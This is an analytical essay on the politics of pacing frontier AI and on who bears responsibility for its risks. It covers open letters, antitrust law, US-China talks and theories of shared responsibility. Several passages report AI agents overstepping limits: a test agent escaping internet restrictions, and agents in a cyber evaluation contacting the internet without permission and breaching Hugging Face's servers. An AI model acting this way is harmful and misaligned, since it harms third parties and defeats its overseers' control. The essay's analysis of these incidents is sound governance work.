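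The model also greatly simplifies the race by assuming that one team wins everything and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Real companies share a market and release new AI models every few months. They therefore have repeated chances to reward a rival's restraint or respond to a broken promise, which should make cooperation easier than in a one-off race. This advantage would disappear if one company expected recursive self-improvement to put it permanently ahead.

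### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", many people inside the companies said they were caught in such a race. The letter had 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison puts the number at 1,324 and lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories.

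The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world lacks such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that they argued no company or country can slow development alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

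The frontier lab employees' open letter asked for the ability to slow down, which let people sign even if they disagreed about whether to use it. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, was more alarmed and compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Zvi argues for preparing early because coordination would otherwise either fail or happen through much worse mechanisms. The letter did not settle any of the conditions for a credible pause that Anthropic had listed in June.

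### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

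Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's.
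2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. A company could then find out whether its rivals were keeping their promises, which addresses the weakness of promises in the two-firm example. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic adopted this step without waiting for others and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

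Bank supervisors, however, answer to the state, while an evaluator that a company chooses and pays may hesitate to report bad news. An opinion article, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, points out that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator can also find that a company has broken a rule but have no power to enforce it.

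The second step would change the pace most. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes agreements in which companies could limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, and their use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate, its developer could not train it further until it passed certain alignment tests.

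Musk endorsed the plan but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse but do much less about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies before any release. For this reason, Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment.

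### Antitrust law

American competition law may forbid the agreement that Amodei's second step requires. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including bare agreements to restrict output. A safety motive would probably not make such an agreement legal. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as one of these. It would view companies much more favorably if they did safety research together but each set its own timetable.

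Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that safety work needs an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division now, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Officials point to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. Neither that statement nor the officials' assurances clearly cover an agreement about how fast to develop a product.

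Companies also have less guidance than they used to. In December 2024, the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and it had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Lawyers were still debating the matter in November at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's symposium *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

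Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption are trying to protect themselves from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leaders' lead. An exemption could reduce the danger if it covered only published safety limits, excluded prices and customers, and required government supervision. A law that set the limits would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree on anything.

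### Pauses without an agreement

Both leading companies have slowed parts of their work without waiting for a rival to do the same. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

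OpenAI stopped again in September after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Later that month, according to Reuters, it shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

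These pauses count against the claim that no company can ever slow down alone. After an incident, a company has its own reasons to stop, such as avoiding another attack, a lawsuit or new regulation. In the two-firm example, this is like raising the loss from 100 to 300. But the pauses followed visible failures, and the ones that had ended by October had lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up a year of progress over a danger that had not yet appeared.

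Governments have also forced delays. Fortune reports that export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

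Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims of the talks. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. Afterwards, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this.

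An incident channel could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, which matters if AI agents can break into foreign networks without orders. Both countries could use it without limiting their AI development. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so a limit seems unlikely while he is president. The talks might still make a later agreement easier, because officials would already know one another and have shared methods for testing models.

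### A ban on superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to stop the AI race. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. In November 2026 US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban and an urgent pause on advanced AI development. That month Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

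A month after the statement, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that shows what a ban might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor smaller runs above 10^22. Anyone who owns AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia model, would have to keep them in facilities open to inspection. People could still use existing AI models.

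The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the draft's most intrusive part, but without it the limit on computing power would soon become ineffective. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be built within the limit in a little over four years.

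### What inspectors could verify

Verification is easiest for hardware. The most capable models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers, and the data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, follow their sales and check how their owners use them. The draft treaty relies heavily on these checks.

Research is much harder to verify. A few people can work out a better training method on paper, and a data centre where AI systems do research may look much like one where they answer customers' questions. Verifying limits on recursive self-improvement would therefore require inspectors inside the companies, with access to internal records. A government that considers its AI companies a military asset might refuse to admit foreign inspectors.

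Some deals may not need full verification. *IAEA Solution* (2022) takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons. In the paper's model, the leader in a technology shares some advances with a country that is behind, and both hold back from the most dangerous work. This can succeed even when neither can check on the other, although under some conditions the technological gap between them must be neither too small nor too large.

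### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed a method that requires much less trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival trying would sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter states from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

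This approach could work without a treaty, because governments can already spy on and hack one another. But unlike a nuclear attack, which is easy to recognise, a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial research until very late. A state could strike too early and start an unnecessary war, or strike too late to stop the bid. Fear of sabotage would also give governments a reason to hide their data centres, which would make inspections harder.

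Clear limits and some openness would reduce the risk of a mistake, so deterrence might work better with a treaty that defines what counts as a violation. Deterrence would still do little to stop a company from accidentally causing a disaster with a model that no rival considered threatening.

### Resilience and competition instead of central control

Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society more resilient instead, and much of that work needs little central coordination. Hospitals can secure their networks and cities can stockpile protective equipment without any agreement on how fast to develop AI. These defences would also work against criminals and governments that would never sign an agreement. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, says existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", and Kanter thinks companies can deliver safe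 products without coordinating.

Competition can make companies more careful, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This only works for practices that recruits or customers can see and care about. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's success also makes its rivals race faster towards superintelligence.

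Commercial pressure has also overridden caution in other industries. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Boeing with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and kept research on recombinant DNA from getting ahead of safety. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, which ultimately led to deaths.

Resilience can also make firms less careful. Suppose better defences reduce each firm's loss in the two-firm example from 300 to 100. Both firms would then switch from careful to fast, and the risk of disaster would rise from 2% to 20%. Each firm's expected loss from disaster would rise from 6 to 20, even though each disaster would do less damage. Real companies may not react so sharply, but defences are a better substitute for coordination when companies still have to pay for the harm they cause.

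### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei accepts part of the objection. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, and he wants to protect that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

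That makes his third step harder, because China would have to cooperate with countries that were trying to keep it behind. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, dismissed the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The plan also conflicts with the bargain in *IAEA Solution*, where the leader shares technology in exchange for restraint. Chip controls may give democracies time to slow down, but the United States might have to relax some of them to get a treaty.

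In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how much a lead in AI is worth. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a slightly better model would result in military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a broader case that racing is against a country's own interest. It grants that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma if the usual assumptions hold, but disputes those assumptions. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, may bring less than governments expect and makes rivals more likely to race as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

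These authors think the loss, on the scale of the two-firm example, is closer to 300 than to 100. If both governments came to believe that, they would slow down without needing to trust each other. If only one did, it would face a rival that still preferred to race and would need either deterrence or an enforceable treaty. Shared testing and incident reports could therefore change what the governments do by changing their beliefs about the risk, even if the talks produced no binding limits.

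### Open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. Axios reports fears that Chinese open-weight models are catching up and spreading advanced capabilities beyond any government's control. If so, a slowdown by a few American companies might only change which models people use.

No agreement can recall an open model once it has been released. But training a new frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, so limits on large training runs could cover open models too. Developers of open models also learn from the leading companies, partly through distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers. If the leading companies slowed down, these developers would have less to copy. Open models could still reach the present frontier, so governments would need defences against misuse in any case.

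### The cost of delay

Slowing down also postpones the benefits. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could also hurt many people financially, even if they have never used the technology.

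About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. A one-year delay would save as many people alive today if it reduced the risk of human extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who puts that risk at 5% could easily think a year of safety work would achieve this, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would have to reject the delay on these grounds. A delay in which the companies did no extra safety work would lead to just as many deaths and do little to reduce the risk.

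## On what grounds can responsibility be assigned?

Slowing AI development, testing models and preparing for emergencies all require someone to do the work and answer for it. People who agree the work is necessary still disagree about whose job it is, partly because they use "responsible" in two senses.

### Blame and duty

A party is to blame for a past harm if it caused the harm and has no good excuse. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about or prevent it, and a party can have this duty without having done anything wrong. For example, a doctor should treat a patient who is ill from smoking, even though the doctor did not cause the illness.

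Blame often depends on an earlier duty. A doctor who fails to turn up is to blame because treating the patient was already the doctor's job. So giving companies and governments duties now helps settle who is to blame if the transition goes badly. But knowing who caused one accident does not settle who should prevent the next, because whoever caused the first may be bankrupt or bad at prevention.

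### Five grounds for a duty

The most intuitive reason to give a party a duty is that it caused the risk. Frontier developers are the obvious candidates because they train the models, but those models also depend on chips, investors' money, published research and paying customers. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) explains that singling out one cause as important usually involves a judgement about what people expect of each party. For example, an oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, yet count as a main cause because he neglected his duty.

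Responsibility can also be assigned to whoever is most able to act. If someone is drowning off a beach, the strongest swimmer there should usually go in, whoever is at fault. The philosopher David Miller (2001), in *Distributing responsibilities*, objects that this confuses how effective a rescuer would be with how hard the rescue would be on them, since the strongest swimmer may also be the most frightened of the sea. Relying on ability alone would also reward neglect, because a government that never hired an AI specialist could do little about the risk and so would have little duty to try. Economists make a related argument about payment, that the party who can avoid a harm most cheaply should pay for it.

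People who benefit from a risky activity may owe something to those it endangers, even if they did not create the danger. Iwaki (2021) makes a similar argument about the world's affluent, who both contribute to and benefit from the causes of poverty and ecological damage. In AI, this would extend responsibility to investors, chipmakers and customers. But people often receive benefits they did not choose and could not easily refuse. Someone whose pension fund owns Nvidia shares, for example, gains from the AI boom without controlling any training run. Benefiting in this way might be a reason to ask someone to help pay for the transition, but it is a poor reason to put them in charge of it.

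A role can also create a duty. Teachers are responsible for their pupils and governments for public safety, regardless of who caused the danger. Public authority is especially useful when companies are racing, because a government can set one minimum standard for all of them, so a careful company has less reason to fear losing to a careless one. However, most public offices were created before frontier AI, so an important job may not be assigned to anyone. Governments also compete with one another. The philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes poor countries that attract investment by exempting export factories from taxes and regulation. A government that wants data centres faces a similar temptation.

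The remaining ground is the vulnerability of the people at risk. Young summarises the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that people have obligations to everyone whose actions they rely on. Those who can do more to reduce other people's vulnerability have greater obligations. AI companies rely on the public for training data, customers and a working internet, so by this argument they owe the public protection. But vulnerability is a better guide to who needs protection than to who should provide it. When a risk threatens everyone on Earth, O'Neill has to choose between possible protectors by their ability to help. Protection can also become paternalism if the people being protected have no say in it. Young cites research on sweatshops which found that employers' monitoring schemes often failed, or even harmed workers, when the workers had no meaningful part in them. Whether the public must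 also consent to a risk is a separate question.

### When the grounds conflict

Miller's article is about what he calls remedial responsibility, a special obligation, not shared equally by everyone, to put a bad situation right. He thinks it would be morally intolerable to leave people suffering when someone could help, so a theory of responsibility has to specify who should help.

Under his connection theory, responsibility depends on links between the people in trouble and those who might help. A party may have caused the situation, be morally at fault for it, be able to put it right, or belong to the same community as the victims. If only one party has such a link, it gets the duty, even if the link is weak. If several do, people have to compare how strong those links are, and no kind of link automatically outranks the others.

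Miller later added two grounds, benefit and "outcome responsibility". A party has outcome responsibility for results that follow from its choices, even when it did nothing wrong. For example, a shop that bankrupts a rival by winning customers fairly is outcome responsible for the bankruptcy but not to blame for it.

Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that the connection theory could let the guilty escape responsibility. A country might be morally at fault for causing suffering elsewhere, while the duty to help fell to a richer country. Brooks adds that no international mechanism exists to make the chosen country act or to hold the guilty one to account. The same could happen with AI if a developer caused a disaster and a government had to clean it up.

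Separating the duty to act from the duty to pay answers part of this objection. A government can contain an accident first and bill the developer afterwards. The connection theory is harder to apply to the transition because most of the possible harm has not happened yet. Nobody can be at fault for an extinction that may never occur, although a company can already be at fault for taking reckless risks. Ability and authority therefore matter more for prevention than for dividing up the costs of an accident.

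### Shared responsibility for a race

AI companies often blame competition for their speed. Young heard the same excuse from sweatshop owners, who said they could not afford better conditions because other factories would undercut them. She accepted that this was often plausible. Big retailers rarely owned the factories that made their clothes, and the American chain J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Punishing one factory owner would change little, since other sweatshops would open elsewhere.

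Young defines structural injustice as a situation in which many people and institutions, mostly following accepted rules and pursuing their own goals, together put large groups under a constant threat of domination or deprivation while others benefit. Under the usual "liability model", responsibility falls on whoever caused the harm. Young keeps that model for people who break the law or abuse workers, and adds a "social connection model" for everyone else whose actions help to sustain the system. Those people share a forward-looking duty to change the system, which they can fulfil only by working with others.

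The two-firm example of an AI race fits this description fairly well. Neither firm could make the race safe by itself, so asking one to slow down alone might achieve little. Young would expect both to help change the rules that reward speed. A company that takes part in the race and lobbies against every shared standard would fail in this duty, even if it had never caused an accident.

The victims share the duty. Young thinks sweatshop workers should organise because they have the strongest interest in change and know the most about their conditions. But where employers or governments suppress unions, workers need support from people elsewhere. Applied to the AI transition, this view would give employees, users and the wider public some responsibility for pressing for better rules, without blaming them for the bad ones.

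Young admitted that her model left important questions open, including how much each participant should do. In her posthumous book, *Responsibility for Justice*, she proposed judging this by a party's power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. AI companies and governments have the most power, investors have privilege, and workers whose jobs are at risk have a strong interest in change. Unions and professional bodies are able to act collectively because they already have members they can mobilise.

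A model of responsibility without blame can also be too lenient. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that Young's model plays down the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so voting to continue the Iraq war. AI companies could similarly misuse it by describing the AI race as a system nobody controls, even though their own executives decide how fast to train the next model. Young's defence is that wrongdoers remain to blame when responsibility is shared, and that identifying them does not excuse anyone else.

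### Many hands inside one company

Even when one company clearly caused a harm, it can be hard to say which of its people were responsible. Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for the result.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of the problem. In a "responsibility void", several people's actions lead to an outcome that none of them is responsible for. When responsibility is "fragmented", different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. An engineer might be responsible for ignoring an alarm and a manager for understaffing the night shift, though neither is responsible for the whole disaster.

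Thompson thinks people give up on individual responsibility too early. He holds someone responsible for an outcome if their action or failure to act helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He accepts few excuses. For example, ignorance does not excuse a manager who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely, even if nobody could have predicted the exact mistake.

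He also rejects the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will", which is common in arguments about the AI race. If it excused one company, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for a disaster they all helped make possible. A company might be right that stopping alone would not make the world safer, but it would still be responsible for what it does.

The damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can be far larger than one employee could fairly answer for. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint people whose job is to look for dangerous weaknesses in how the organisation works and correct them or recommend changes. If these people neglect that job, it will be clear who is to blame for the next failure.

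These overseers have to be both independent and knowledgeable, and the two requirements conflict. People who know an organisation well often learn about its problems from friends inside it, which makes independence harder. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants to embed in AI companies would have the same difficulty, because they would learn more than an occasional inspector but work every day with the people they judge.

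Some investigators avoid naming individuals to make agreement easier. The 9/11 Commission did this, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks the choice made the report a worse guide for future officials.

### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who was responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

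The experts considered seven groups, including developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, and "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. "Affected stakeholders" were members of the public, consumers and employees who may be subject to AI decisions without using AI themselves. The experts rated responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

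The experts gave general-purpose developers median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance actors the same ratings on most of them. Affected stakeholders received only 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts rated them and AI users the most vulnerable groups, at 4 or 5 on nearly all risks. One expert explained that stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The experts rated companies that supply data or computing power the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively low responsibility ratings.

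The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical and cost-effective precautions, they still put five risks above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power.

The agreement about developers and governments is useful evidence of what informed people expect. Experts still agreed after three rounds in which they could read objections, and they agreed most at the ends of the scale. Their agreement also counts against leaving the work to either group alone. Saeri and colleagues warn that developers and governments could fail together, because competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage and gives companies a reason to press for weaker rules.

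However, ratings cannot prove that anyone has a duty. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values, so more data would not resolve it. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The survey also did not ask which precautions would work, so a party could receive a rating of 5 for a risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

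A further problem is the definition of responsibility, which combined three things:

- obligation, or how far a party should lead efforts to address the risk;
- capability, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so;
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts gave one score for causal influence, capability and obligation together. Suppose one of them would have scored a developer 5, 3 and 4 on these, and a regulator 2, 5 and 5. Both would average 4, but the developer should perhaps stop what it is doing, while the regulator should use its powers to stop others. The survey also gave no instructions for combining the three parts, so two experts could choose the same score for different reasons.

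Obligation is the conclusion that a party should lead, while capability and causal influence are reasons for thinking so. Combining all three in one score makes it impossible to check whether the experts' reasons support their conclusion. The study also gives causal influence two meanings. Its introduction describes it as allowing harm by failing to act, and a government that neglects to regulate AI fits that description much better than it fits the survey's.

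Separate scores would be especially helpful for suppliers of computing power. Their causal influence may seem small because they do not decide what a model learns, but they could cut off a dangerous training run. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they grouped these companies with data suppliers, which cannot do this. The definition also leaves out benefit, and the ratings do not show who should pay.

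### Businesses, unions and charities

Most discussions of who should manage the transition concentrate on frontier developers and governments. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) examine what other businesses and civil society could do in the RAND report *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed practitioners and observed five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private companies do most of the frontier research and much of AI's impact falls outside direct state control.

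Their report describes three roles. The first, managing technical and operational risks, belongs to companies that develop AI, host it or use it for dangerous tasks. These companies could set up separate AI risk teams, give staff a formal way to escalate warnings, and document the case that a system is safe. A smaller business could start by putting an executive in charge, listing its uses of AI and making sure a person can override important decisions.

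The role of customers, investors and insurers is to make safety profitable. A hospital group could refuse to buy from a developer that lacks proper safeguards, and an insurer could charge that developer more. Employers, unions, charities, professional bodies and community groups would help society cope with the transition, for example by retraining workers, preparing local services for shocks and giving people credible information about AI.

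Cibralic and colleagues base these roles mainly on ability and position. An insurer did not create the danger from AI, but it can influence a developer's costs without waiting for a new law. This makes their proposals quick to adopt but also easy to ignore. A customer who insists on safety may pay more for a slower product while competitors buy the cheaper one. Unions and charities also have far less money than the companies whose effects they would have to manage. The ability of all these groups to help is a reason to include them, but it does not reduce the duties of those who create the risk.

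### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began with a test of how well several OpenAI models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents looked for help outside the test when they got stuck on difficult tasks, and a research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

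OpenAI was the main cause of the breach. It built the models, chose the safeguards and ran the test, and its investigation found that training may have reinforced similar kinds of cheating. Weaknesses in other companies' systems also contributed, but people reasonably expect a company that tests hacking skills to keep the hacking inside the test. No human told the agents to attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This makes OpenAI less blameworthy than a criminal hacker, but it does not reduce OpenAI's role in causing the breach.

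OpenAI also had the best chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security team started to repair the affected system, and the evaluations later resumed. The leaders handling the repair did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

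This is an example of the problem of many hands. Each group had only part of the information, and no single mistake accounts for the whole attack. Thompson's book *Restoring Responsibility* suggests judging junior officials by what an average person in their position could have achieved. By that standard, an on-call worker who saw one alert might have a fair excuse, but the company's leaders have a weaker one. They could have known that agents might cheat, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, because AI researchers had seen simpler forms of cheating for a decade. Thompson would want OpenAI to give a named person the job of connecting such warnings.

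Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. The company had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. Investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

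Hugging Face also bore much of the harm. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service. The agents harmed OpenAI too by reading 956 of its stored secrets, but OpenAI said the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data. Public authorities became involved mainly afterwards. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

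Benefit gives little basis for assigning responsibility in this case, since the agents' efforts did not even improve their test scores. OpenAI gains from knowing what its models can do, which is a reason for it to pay for secure tests, but the public gains from that knowledge too.

On most of these grounds, then, OpenAI is responsible for the July attack. If someone downloaded an open-weight model and used it to carry out a similar attack, different parties would be responsible on different grounds. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The table compares the two cases.

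| Ground | The July attack | A similar attack with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the risk | OpenAI | The attacker, and to some extent the developer who released the model |
| Able to reduce it | OpenAI beforehand; Hugging Face once the attack had begun | The developer before release; afterwards mainly the targets and their software suppliers |
| Benefits | OpenAI and the public, from the tests | The attacker, and everyone who uses open models |
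| Has a role or public authority | OpenAI's security staff; police and prosecutors | Police, courts and national cybersecurity agencies |
| Owes protection to those exposed | OpenAI to outsiders; Hugging Face to its users | Targets to their users; governments to the public |

In the second case, the attacker might be anonymous and the developer could not switch the model off. Hospitals and websites would have to defend themselves even though they had done nothing wrong, and governments would have a duty to help them because few other bodies could coordinate a response. The developer would still have had a duty to consider this danger before releasing the model.

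The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Chinese technology companies and researchers from China and Britain, recommends dividing responsibility by actual control, access to information and ability to respond. In July, OpenAI controlled the agents but had only part of the information. It had weeks of warnings, Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in, and neither could explain the attack until OpenAI combined the two. A public body that received reports from both companies might have connected them sooner. Few governments are ready to do this, since fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in the report had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

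## Should AI companies lead?

Companies that build frontier models usually learn first what the models can do and what has gone wrong with them. In her talk *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Jade Leung (2019) argues that these companies should therefore lead in governing the technology. She gave the talk in 2018, when she was a researcher at Oxford and most people had never used a language model.

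### Leung's argument

Leung defines governance as the norms, processes and institutions that steer people and organisations towards solving a collective action problem across borders. It includes setting rules, producing shared information, getting parties to make commitments and checking that they keep them. She accepts the usual reasons for leaving this to governments: people see states as the only legitimate political authorities, only states can pass laws, and providing public goods is their job.

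She objects that governments are bad at this job. Legislators write rules for a technology as it stands, and it has changed by the time the rules apply. Without specialists who can judge an uncertain technology, governments either restrict it out of fear or do too little, too late. Their authority also ends at their borders. AI companies employ the specialists, see new results immediately and already work in many countries.

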